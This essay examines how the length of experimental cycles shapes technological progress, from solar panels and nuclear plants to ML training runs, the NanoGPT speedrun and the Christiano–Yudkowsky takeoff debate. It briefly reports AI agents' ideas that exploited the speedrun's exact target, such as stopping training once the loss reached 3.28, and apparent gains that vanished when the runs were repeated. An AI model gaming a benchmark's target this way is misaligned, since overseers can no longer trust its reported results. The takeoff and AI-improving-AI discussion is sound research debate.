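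3. Keep the new costs if their total is lower than before, and otherwise go back to the old ones.

In the simplest case, the product has one component, and each attempt draws a new cost that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the current cost is c, the chance that a new draw is lower is also c. A successful draw halves the cost on average, so the expected fall per attempt is c²/2. As the product gets cheaper, successes become both rarer and smaller. The exact average cost after t attempts is 1/(1 + t), so each halving takes about twice as many attempts as the last.

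With connections, an attempt succeeds only if the affected components become cheaper in total. If each change affects d components, including the one the designer picked, the long-run exponent is

α = 1 / (γ × d)

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. The total number of components doesn't affect this exponent. The following table applies the formula with γ = 1 and a constant rate of attempts.

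| Components affected by each change | Increase in total attempts needed to halve the cost | Long-run cost saving from halving the cycle time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 50% |
| 3 | 8-fold | 21% |
| 10 | 1,024-fold | 7% |

Faster prototyping helps much more when engineers can change a product's parts independently. If the parts are tightly connected, redesigning the connections may help more than prototyping faster.

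Real components differ in how many others they affect. In the model, the component that is hardest to improve eventually accounts for most of the cost and limits progress. If there is only one bottleneck, costs stay flat for long periods and then drop sharply when someone improves it. If there are many, costs decline smoothly because the separate improvements average out.

In the model, designers search blindly. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better, as the Wrights did by testing wings separately from the rest of the aircraft.

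Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested the central prediction on 27 technologies whose performance had improved by 3% to 65% a year. They took about 100 highly cited patents for each technology and counted six words that often indicate trouble between parts, such as "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome". The rate of improvement correlated with the inverse of this count at 0.56, which accounted for about 31% of the variation. When they repeated this on random sets of 14 technologies, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.81.

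The word count is a rough measure. Aircraft had the highest count, as expected, but CT and MRI scanners had some of the lowest, which is surprising for such intricate machines. The result still supports the model, in which connections slow improvement.

### Solar panels and nuclear plants

A factory can make thousands of solar panels in the time it takes to build one nuclear reactor. *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) examined whether small units have an advantage across energy technologies by comparing unit size, in megawatts, with the learning rate.

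Technologies with smaller units tended to have higher learning rates, and unit size accounted for 33% of the variation (R² = 0.33). The usual learning rate includes savings from building larger units, so Wilson and colleagues also calculated a version that removes those savings and counts the number of units made. The R² was again 0.33. Judging by the reported p-values, the samples contained about 31 technologies for the usual measure and 15 for the adjusted one. *Figure 5.15* from the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, shows the same tendency among 41 technologies.

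Nuclear power and equipment for removing sulphur from power-station smoke were the two extreme exceptions. Both had strongly negative learning rates, meaning that costs rose as experience accumulated. At a learning rate of −10%, for example, each doubling of output would make the next unit 10% more expensive.

Wilson and colleagues studied 350 electricity projects and found that the risk of cost overruns tended to rise with size for nuclear, hydroelectric and fossil-fuel plants. It tended to fall for solar and wind farms, probably because a larger solar farm consists of more copies of the same panel.

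Cycle time can explain at most part of the contrast between panel and reactor costs. A panel manufacturer can change a production step and examine the next batch, while a reactor builder may wait years to learn whether a change has worked. A long cycle can explain why costs fall slowly, but costs rise only if something else changes, such as safety requirements, wages or the design itself.

Large units don't always get more expensive, either. Wilson and colleagues cite an estimate that bigger plants account for almost three quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970. Larger factories account for over a third of the fall in the cost of solar modules between 2001 and 2012. A manufacturer with equally short cycles but a small factory would have missed those savings.

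### How much is due to cycle time?

Small technologies differ from large ones in many ways besides cycle time. Among the energy technologies Wilson and colleagues studied, the cost of a unit accounted for 80% of the variation in how long it lasts. Among those that consumers and industry use, unit cost also accounted for 77% of the variation in the number of parts. Cheap, simple products also attract more manufacturers and are easier to standardise. Wilson and colleagues compared two variables at a time, without holding the others constant, and warn that their comparisons omit many influences.

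Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, come closer to measuring cycle time. They looked at the age of the earlier patents that each patent cites, which is lower when inventors build on one another's results quickly. Across 28 technologies, the average age ranged from 6.7 to 18.3 years, and technologies that cited newer patents tended to improve faster (the correlation between average age and rate of improvement was −0.59).

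The relationship held with some controls but not others. When Benson and Magee controlled for how recent a technology's patents were and how often other patents cited them, technologies whose patents cited work one year newer improved about 1.8 percentage points more per year. The relationship disappeared when they instead controlled for the number of citations a patent received within three years. That number reflects both an invention's importance and how quickly others take it up, so the regression could not separate the two.

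The direction of causation is also uncertain. In a field that improves quickly for any reason, old patents soon become irrelevant, so inventors cite newer ones. Benson and Magee say it would be wrong to treat their patent measures as causes of faster improvement.

They also found that the total number of patents, a rough measure of inventive effort, had a correlation of only 0.33 with improvement, which may be due to chance. The experience curve makes this less surprising, because a steady rate of improvement on that curve depends on how fast output grows rather than on how large it already is.

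In separate studies, unit size, connections between parts and the age of cited work each account for about a third of the variation. These shares can't be added, because small products tend to have fewer parts and probably shorter cycles. Cycle time could account for much or little of the pattern.

A fairer test would change the cycle time and keep everything else the same. Dairy breeders came close when DNA tests let them select bulls years earlier, and even then the benefit differed between American and French herds. In engineering, the Wrights are one of the better comparisons, because the same two people pursued the same goal before and after building their wind tunnel. But the tunnel made their trials more reliable as well as more numerous. Their earlier bicycle tests were also quick, but the brothers abandoned them because they could not control the conditions.

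## How long is one cycle in machine learning research?

Machine learning researchers use small models much as the Wright brothers used small wings. They test an idea on a model that trains in minutes, then use the result to decide how to train one that takes months. The short and long training runs are two of several nested feedback loops.

### From parameter updates to new chips

The fastest loop is the parameter update. A computer measures how badly a model predicts a batch of text, calculates which way to shift each parameter to reduce the error, and shifts them all slightly. The next update starts from the new values. Unlike mutations, which arise whether or not they help, these shifts are calculated to improve the model. METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI systems, started one set of tests from a small language model that trained in 85.56 seconds. That run took roughly 1,450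 updates, or about one every 0.06 seconds.

| Loop | What changes | Duration of one round |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter update | The model's parameters | 0.06 seconds in a small model |
| Small experiment | One idea in the training code | One to ten minutes |
| Series of runs at growing scale | The method for training a large model | Probably days to weeks |
| Post-training round | The model's skills and behaviour | Hours to a first result, probably days or weeks in all |
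| Frontier pretraining run | The base model, which post-training then refines | About three months |
| Model release | The product that customers use | One to four months |
| New generation of chips | The hardware | One to two years |

The slowest of these loops takes at least 500 million times as long as the fastest. Companies rarely publish how long a post-training round or a series of runs takes, so the figures in those two rows are rough. The *Athanor* agent was still examining early results after twelve hours.

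Developers can release models more often than the length of a pretraining run would suggest, because they can overlap pretraining runs or repeat post-training on a base model they already have. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses 13 base models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5 in 2022, or roughly one every four months. Other developers have released models more frequently. The AI company Prime Intellect used Anthropic's Opus 4.7 for *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, published in May 2026, and both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 for *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published that August.

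### Frontier runs have become longer

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, examined 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute at its release. Their training times grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5), doubling roughly every two years. The examples below come from Epoch AI's list of training times. Compute is in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations.

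| Model | Published | Training time | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 days | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 64 days | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 days | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 days | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 89 days | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 days | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |

Most of the increase in this table came before 2023. Grok 3 used 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 but took slightly less time to train, because its developer used more and faster chips. Developers with less computing power sometimes train for longer. Falcon-180B took 180 days in 2023, and EXAONE 4.0 took 133 days in 2025. The list's newest entry is from July 2025, so the trend may have changed since.

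A long run also occupies chips that a company could use for other work. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* considers a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly 50 times the compute used to train GPT-4. In early 2025, that run would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, leaving fewer for customers and experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work.

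### The longest worthwhile run

A developer with a fixed budget and release date can use better chips and algorithms by starting training later, but then has less time to train. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) works out the best time to start.

Let g be the combined growth rate of hardware and algorithms, and L the length of the run in years. A run that starts L years before the deadline uses technology that is worse than the deadline's by a factor of e^(−gL). Its effective compute is therefore proportional to

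L × e^(−gL)

The derivative with respect to L is (1 − gL) × e^(−gL). It is positive for short runs, negative for long ones, and zero when

L = 1/g

Sevilla and colleagues first estimated hardware improvement at 0.281 a year, which gives a longest worthwhile run of 3.6 years. Adding their estimate for algorithms, 0.541 a year, shortens it to 1.2 years. Epoch AI now uses faster rates, with algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year and hardware delivering 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. The combined rate, g, is then ln(3) + ln(1.35), or 1.40 a year, and the longest worthwhile run, L, is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. The 90% confidence interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

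Runs somewhat shorter or longer than the optimum achieve almost as much. With g at 1.40, a run of six months or a year achieves 94% of the maximum effective compute, while a three-month run achieves 67% and a two-year run 46%. Faster algorithmic progress shortens the optimal run. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, the top of Epoch AI's range, L would fall to 5.7 months.

The result also depends on what the developer can change during a run. If budgets are rising and the developer can't add chips after starting, waiting becomes more attractive, and the 2022 rates give 6.5 months. If the developer can add chips but has to keep the original algorithms, the same rates give 10.2 months. Sevilla and colleagues accept that the model doesn't fit a developer who rents a small share of a cloud provider's chips, and who would do better to wait and then rent many chips for a short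 time.

Developers don't seem to plan this way. In 2023, students working with Epoch AI researchers compared the model with 95 past training runs. On average, the runs used chips that had been on the market for two and a half years and delivered about half as much computing per dollar as the best available. Longer runs did not generally use worse chips than shorter runs from the same year, although the supposed trade-off implies that they would. One reason is that chips improve in jumps, so delaying a three-month run by a few weeks usually gives access to the same chips. People involved with EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, told the students that they didn't plan around future hardware. The students were more than 95% confident that the model failed to describe past decisions, though they found most of its upper limits plausible.

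Epoch AI concedes much of this in its reply, saying that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. It still expects a limit of roughly a year to hold, at least while hardware and algorithms keep improving at recent rates. Competition could enforce such a limit without anyone calculating it, because a rival who starts later with better methods can overtake a very long run. But the limit does not explain why most frontier runs have lasted only three months. The attention and market share lost by releasing late explain that better.

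Based on its fitted trend, Epoch AI expects frontier training runs to reach 8.6 months around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Applying the same growth rate to Grok 3's 90 days of training gives about April 2028. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stop getting longer, developers could make up for the lost growth by building larger clusters faster or by spreading a run across several clusters, as they did for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

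### The NanoGPT speedrun

While frontier runs grew longer, one public competition made a small run more than 30 times shorter. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants compete to train a language model in the least time on eight Nvidia H100 chips, stopping when its loss on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28. The rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) allow contestants to change almost everything except the text. Contestants must submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target, with less than a 1% probability that luck explains the result.

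| Date | Record | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Starting point, a copy of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon, a new rule for updating parameters |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | A software library for processing long stretches of text |
| 16 January 2025 | 2.99 minutes | Several small changes |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | 57 further records |
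| June 2026 | 1.29 minutes | An automated research system |

The record time for the NanoGPT speedrun fell by a factor of 15 in the first eight months, then roughly halved in the next fourteen. Records came more often in the second period, but each cut the time by an average of 1.3%, compared with 13% in the first. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists typical gains from autumn 2025, when 16 changes saved an estimated 28 seconds in total and none saved more than four.

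Contestants had used up many of the ideas they could borrow. METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by origin and found that techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries had made training 6.7 times faster. Adapted techniques contributed a factor of 3.0, and new inventions a factor of 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records came from a new invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

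The length of a training run is also a poor guide to the cycle time here. In early 2025, preparing the code for its first run took about five minutes, longer than the three-minute run. METR calculated from interviews and an AI model's estimates that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, enough time for some 670 runs of 86 seconds. Two leading contestants said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," one said. Making the run ten seconds shorter would hardly shorten the cycle for someone who needs days to find the next idea.

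### AI agents join in

AI agents can run experiments around the clock, so quick tests may help them more than they help human researchers. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested only whether agents could reproduce 19 known improvements. By April 2026, the official history listed four new records credited to agents, each working with a human partner. METR judged that none of the four involved a deep idea, but one agent found a problem that no human contestant had noticed: the software had been ignoring a setting for months.

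Prime Intellect gave agents much more computing power on a related track, where the aim is to reach the target loss in the fewest updates. In two weeks, two agents did about 10,000 runs, or 30 an hour. The better agent needed 2,930 updates, compared with the human record of 2,990, but it built on methods people had published during the competition. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents failed to improve on the starting point.

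In June 2026 an automated system cut the main speedrun record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, according to Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026). Recursive chose the speedrun partly because it gives quick, clear feedback. For its August study, Prime Intellect removed internet access and tested 18 models in 153 runs on the track that counts updates. The starting point was 3,290 updates and the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 2,726 in less than nine days, closing 82% of the gap. Prime Intellect still found no fundamentally new method. The models had mostly similar ideas, but the best ones experimented more carefully, repeating borderline tests and returning to rejected ideas after other parts of the code had changed.

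This care matters because two runs of the same code can end with different losses. An agent that tries many variants and keeps the best score will sometimes keep a lucky one. In METR's tests, GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants. If 650 useless variants each had a 1% chance of passing a test, six or seven would pass. When METR repeated the agents' runs, the apparent gains of two older models disappeared. GPT-5.5 kept a gain of about 1%, and Opus 4.8 kept about 1.5%.

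### From small models to large ones

A real gain on a small model may be useless on a large one. The speedrun model has 124 million parameters, while frontier models have hundreds of billions or more. But the Chinese developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon, the speedrun's best-known success. Jordan also applied the speedrun's October 2024 methods to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. That model matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common-sense reasoning for $233 of computing, compared with $576 for an earlier reproduction.

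Other speedrun methods probably won't transfer. Jordan doubts that methods that impose extra structure on the model, such as a cap on its raw prediction scores, will do so. The competition's maintainer was willing to accept about 70% of the ideas from METR's agents, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. Some of the ideas exploited the exact target, for example by stopping training as soon as the loss reached 3.28.

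The best settings can also change with model size. Nanochat's developers, who run an open-source project for training small language models, had tuned the amount of text per update on a model that trains in about five minutes. Doubling that amount cut a larger model's training time by about 5%.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, describe a similar problem with whole areas of research. They trained small models with different combinations of methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. Strict filtering could also leave so little text that a large model has to train on the same pages dozens of times.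 Many improvements in model design prevent large runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Small runs rarely have these problems, so they can't show how much those improvements help.

Researchers reduce the risk by testing an idea at several sizes. Loss tends to fall smoothly as compute increases, and a scaling law describes the curve:

loss = E + a × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, E is a floor that the loss can't go below no matter how much compute is used, and a and b depend on the training method. A small experiment measures one point on this curve, and researchers need several points to find b, which sets how quickly the loss approaches the floor.

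In this invented example, E is zero, and every tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by 10% with method A and by 12% with method B.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss with method A | Loss with method B |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.00 | 3.10 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.70 | 2.73 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.43 | 2.40 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.59 | 1.44 |

A researcher who tested only at 10¹⁸ would reject method B, which works better in a large run. Testing at the next two sizes as well would reveal the mistake with a tiny fraction of the compute needed for a run at 10²⁴. Many important discoveries may be like method B. METR cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the biggest efficiency gains came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale.

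Extrapolation can still go wrong. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the coding-model company Magic, reports four runs from about 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP. Their losses on private code were 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte. The loss fell by 10% and 9% over the first two steps, then by 4% over the last. If the runs were exactly tenfold apart, extending the average percentage drop across the first three would have predicted 0.183 for the largest. A floor such as E makes some slowing likely, but the floor is hard to estimate from a few small runs. A fitted trend can also go out of date when methods change. According to Cotra and colleagues, loss across OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

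Testing at several sizes also lengthens the cycle. With a fixed number of chips, a run that uses ten times the compute takes ten times as long. In a series of four runs, each using ten times the compute of the one before, if the largest takes 30 days, the next largest takes three days, the third seven hours and the smallest 43 minutes. Researchers who skip the largest run get their answer in less than four days instead of 33, but they have to extrapolate ten times further to reach a frontier model.

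## Do many small, fast steps add up to gradual progress?

Improvements to a well-studied machine learning system tend to be small. Recent records in the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, cut training time by an average of 1.3% each. Gradualists expect AI to keep improving in small steps up to and past human level, with each level of ability giving some warning of the next. Their opponents answer that evolution also took small steps to produce human intelligence, but the effects of that intelligence on the world were sudden.

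### Why each step should be small

Christiano argues that somebody will build a slightly worse version of a technology before the best version, because the worse version is easier to build. He adds that AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would have almost as large an effect on economic growth and military power. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes his example that AI will be good enough to produce about 50% economic growth before it is good enough to produce 100%. His post *Arguments about fast takeoff* says this kind of argument has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

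The second premise is less obvious, because worse versions of some things are useless. Christiano argues that developers optimise for usefulness, so if a general ability to learn and reason is very valuable, they will accept higher costs or lower speed to get an early, weak form of it. The ability should then appear first in that weak form and improve from there.

Competition should also use up the large, easy gains early. In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano predicted that technologies are easier to improve when people have spent little on them, so a neglected field can improve suddenly when a well-funded team arrives. He estimated that the world was then spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and guessed that spending would reach trillions before AI transformed the economy. By then, a newcomer would find mostly small improvements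 left. Investors would also have reason to act early, because if some budget could buy an AI able to take over the world, half that budget should have bought a very profitable one six months before.

Yudkowsky accepts that every breakthrough has precursors, but he doubts that a precursor with 95% of the technology has even 10% of the effect. For example, no cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas appeared a year earlier and carried a tenth as many transactions. His main example from AI is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which added little to existing AI technology but still broke the trend in Go-playing strength.

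Christiano thinks Yudkowsky overestimates how far DeepMind's game-playing programs departed from the trend. He would plot playing strength against research spending, which rose steeply when a large team took over from lone programmers. He admitted that he didn't know the history in detail. If he is right, AlphaGo shows how progress can jump when spending rises suddenly in a field that had little investment, and general AI won't be such a field.

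### When AI takes over from human researchers

Christiano applies the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. He expects it to overtake human researchers when it improves AI about as fast as they do. If people need a year to make AI systems twice as useful, the first AI to match them should also need about a year. It would be surprising if the first AI to overtake them doubled its abilities every ten seconds, because a slower AI that doubled its abilities every month should have overtaken them already.

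A simple example illustrates his view. Suppose human researchers produce one unit of progress a year, and AI's contribution starts at an eighth of a unit and doubles annually. Total progress is then 1.125 units in the first year, followed by 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5. Progress speeds up around the fourth year, when AI contributes as much as the human researchers, but each year's total is less than twice the previous year's.

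The NanoGPT speedrun has roughly followed this pattern so far. An automated system set the June 2026 record by cutting the time by 2.8%, a larger cut than a typical human record made in the preceding year, but of the same order of magnitude. The speedrun is a narrow test because all competitors work on the same short program.

Christiano thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely in one case: if people refuse to use AI for AI research, or can't, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day start. Although he argues for gradual progress, he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

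Yudkowsky (2013) objects in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that a slight change in a feedback loop's gain can completely change its behaviour. His example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that the physicist Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the pile led on average to k neutrons in the next round of fission. A chain of fissions dies out if k is below 1 and grows without limit if k is above 1.

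Fermi's team pulled out a control rod in steps, often six inches at a time. The radiation rose after each step and then levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that this time the radiation would keep climbing. With k at 1.0006, the radiation doubled every two minutes. The team shut the pile down after 28 minutes, or 14 doublings, by which time the radiation had grown about 16,000-fold.

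The reaction was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Yudkowsky notes that if k had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. Each cycle would still have added 0.06%, but the cycles would have been 1,200 times shorter, so the 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds.

Gradualists can draw some comfort from the pile as well. Below the critical point, each neutron that starts a chain produces a total of

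1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

neutrons. This is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when k is 0.99, and 1,000 when k is 0.999. An observer who recorded the level after every step would therefore see it climb steeply before the pile became critical. Fermi knew what to record because he understood fission. Yudkowsky, who offers the pile as an illustration and not as an analogy, thinks nobody understands intelligence nearly as well.

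### The argument from human origins

Yudkowsky's main evidence against gradualism is the human species. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects his 2008 blog exchange with the economist Robin Hanson. In one post, "Surprised by Brains", two observers who have never seen intelligence argue about early humans. The sceptic points out that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything remarkable, and argues that because humans share 95% of their genome with chimpanzees, chimpanzees should do anything humans can do 95% as well. The believer suggests that in a billion years, brains might take as little as a decade to design a machine with a thousand parts. The sceptic finds this absurd, but humans have already far exceeded the prediction.

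Hanson replied that the jump depended on a barrier between species. Early humans could not pass a useful change in the brain to chimpanzees, so it could spread only as humans spread. People can copy one another's inventions, which limits the inventor's lead. Yudkowsky answered that AI systems might trade improvements among themselves, but a person can't install a better brain algorithm. Hanson's point bears more on whether one AI project would leave the others behind than on whether AI in general could suddenly outstrip people.

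In the next post, Yudkowsky suggested how a steady process can produce a jump. During human evolution, one change may have made the next more valuable. Skill at modelling other individuals could have led to better self-knowledge, then to language, then to politics, where outwitting rivals was an advantage. Natural selection need not have sped up for this to happen; as he put it, "walking at a constant rate, we fell up the stairs". He called this sequence a guess and warned that it is a single case involving a process very different from human thought.

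Yudkowsky later tried to estimate the returns on this process from the fossil record. He argues that better brains did not become much harder to evolve as they improved, because going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He acknowledges that anyone can choose fossils to suit an argument, so he also cites brain size, which grew at a steady or slightly rising rate. He adds that if improvements had become much harder to evolve, other species should have had time to nearly catch up. Many species are poisonous, for instance, and none has poison so superior that it dominates the rest.

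Selection on brains may have become stronger as human life came to depend more on thinking, which could hide falling returns. Yudkowsky thinks stronger selection can explain only part of the record, because if each improvement had brought only a tiny advantage, most would have disappeared by chance and the rest would have spread too slowly.

He also argues that evolution can't build much new machinery quickly. A mutation that helps only the carriers of an earlier mutation can't spread widely until the earlier one is common. This would explain why, after a few hundred thousand generations, the human brain still looks like a scaled-up chimpanzee brain. A fairly modest redesign therefore seems to have had enormous consequences.

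The evidence on returns is weaker than the evidence that the jump happened. Brain size is a poor measure of ability, and fitness is not a measure of intelligence. If early humans preferred the cleverest mates, as some theories of sexual selection hold, a slight mental advantage could have brought many more offspring. Yudkowsky concedes that an AI trying to solve a scientific problem would not get such outsized rewards for a slight advantage.

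### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano accepts that the jump happened but attributes it to what evolution selects for. A chimpanzee's reproductive success depends little on its ability to invent tools or pass on knowledge, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees far better at these things could have gone unused for millions of years. Evolution doesn't select traits for their value to later generations, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by teaching others. Once conditions changed and these skills became advantageous, such changes could spread quickly.

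On this account, whatever a process optimises improves smoothly, while other traits can change abruptly. Lenski's bacteria may be a small example, since the ability to eat citrate appeared suddenly while average fitness rose smoothly. Christiano expects the usefulness of AI to increase smoothly too, because developers have wanted useful systems from the start.

In the debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance, because it gives a reason why AI might differ from evolution but doesn't establish what curve AI progress will follow. Whatever evolution was selecting for, a small change to a chimpanzee-like brain was enough to extend what it could build from stone axes to nuclear power stations. AI researchers could come across a similar change.

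Yudkowsky conceded that the curve should look different when developers aim for generality, and he found it very plausible that AI will become general at an earlier and weaker stage than animals did. But a company with a promising AI system could try to multiply the system's brainpower a hundredfold by buying more chips, which early humans couldn't do with their own brains.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's reply. The reply holds only if simple changes were available that would have made chimpanzees much better at culture, and if people avoid similar oversights when they build AI. Ngo gave very rough confidence levels of 50% for the first condition and 30% for the second.

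His doubt about the first comes partly from experiments on how people copy skills. If each attempt to pass on a skill succeeds with probability p, the skill lasts for an average of 1/(1 − p) attempts, which is 10 at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Culture might therefore have been of little use to animals with poor memories, then rapidly become valuable as their general abilities improved. Ngo gave this explanation a 40% chance of being the most important one, against 45% for Christiano's and 15% for the possibility that culture was too complex for other animals to acquire. A similar threshold in AI could produce a jump even if developers had wanted the ability all along.

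*Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)…?*, a reply to Ngo on the Alignment Forum, argues that such changes probably exist, given human evolution. The important question is then whether AI researchers would fail to find the equivalent changes.

### What researchers can overlook

Ngo gives several reasons to think they might. Researchers have neglected good ideas before. Most of the field lost interest in neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in their book *Perceptrons*. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen culture would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees.

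Short cycles help only if somebody thinks of the idea to test. Prime Intellect's AI agents could test ideas around the clock, but they made no progress on the speedrun when every idea had to be new. Fast trials can cover every variation on a known method without leading to a different one.

An idea that arrives late can also cause a larger jump because compute has grown in the meantime. This happens if ideas and compute are complements, meaning that an idea is worth more when more compute is available. If they are substitutes, extra compute makes up for missing ideas and smooths progress. Ngo was very uncertain which is the case, but leaned towards complements for modern AI.

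In the invented scaling laws used earlier, switching from method A to method B reduces the loss by 1% at 10²⁰ FLOP and by 9% at 10²⁴. Researchers who discover B early barely notice the change and improve smoothly afterwards, while those who discover it late get most of the benefit at once. Research by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that many important methods are like B, which supports Ngo on this point. Testing ideas at several sizes makes such a method easier to recognise, but only after someone has proposed it.

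Ngo still worries about what training optimises. Developers want useful AI, but usefulness is hard to measure, so they may train systems on whatever demanding tasks are easiest to score and hope the skills carry over. GPT-3, for example, learned to predict text and turned out to be able to do other things. The abilities developers care about would then be side effects of training, as culture was a side effect of evolution, and could appear just as abruptly. Christiano thinks this applies to single training runs but not to the field as a whole, which keeps adjusting its methods to get more useful systems. Ngo finds that plausible for the past, but expects the problem to grow as AI becomes more general.

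Christiano also mentions a reason the economic effects could stay smooth. People can do the parts of a job that an AI can't, so an AI with uneven abilities is still worth paying for, while an animal has to manage everything itself. This smooths the effects most while people remain in the process. Ngo concluded that Christiano's reply was plausible but "far from fully convincing", and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

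### Jumps in the history of technology

If jumps are rare in other technologies, that is some reason to expect few in AI. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated in 2020, measured jumps by how many years ahead of its previous trend a technology moved:

size of jump in years = (progress since the last record / past progress per year) − years since the last record

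In the group's example, a quantity has been growing by two units a year and reaches 600. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the jump is 95 years.

AI Impacts looked at 38 trends, including bridge spans, explosives, chess programs and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Some had short or noisy records, so the researchers also judged whether each jump clearly broke the earlier trend, and called those that did "robust".

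| | Jumps of at least 10 years | Jumps of at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| All jumps | 88, in 20 trends | 39, in 15 trends |
| Robust jumps | 20, in 16 trends | 14, in 12 trends |

Ten events accounted for the 14 large robust jumps, since one event can affect several trends. These events include the first transatlantic telegraph cables and the first nuclear weapons. Conventional explosives had become about four times as powerful per unit of weight over a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons were about 2,000 times as powerful as the best of them.

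We can't infer the odds of a jump in AI from these figures. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share with a large, robust one, 32%, is a loose upper limit for similar technologies. Some of the records cover short periods and may miss jumps at other times. The size of a jump also depends on the curve that researchers fit to the past. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing exponentially, but 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth was already accelerating, as the record suggests.

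*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how steady progress can produce a jump by crossing a threshold. Aeroplanes became faster and could fly further each year, but they had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. In 1919 one did, at about four times the speed of the fastest liners. Someone could have predicted the record by following aircraft range and speed separately, but not from earlier crossing times alone.

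Other results fit Christiano's view that neglected measures jump more. Trends in secondary features of products, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. The German army's Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles into the air. The previous record was about one mile, probably because few people had wanted a gun that sacrificed accuracy and destructive power for range. Neither of the two AI trends, chess strength and image recognition, contained a jump of ten years or more.

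AI Impacts did not test whether jumps are rarer where cycles are shorter. Grace lists the effects of the speed of progress and direct effort as questions for later work. Several of the ten events were huge single projects, such as an Egyptian pyramid and the George Washington Bridge, whose builders could not try many versions. Chess programs improved smoothly, and their programmers were able to try many versions. But these few cases also differ in many other ways.

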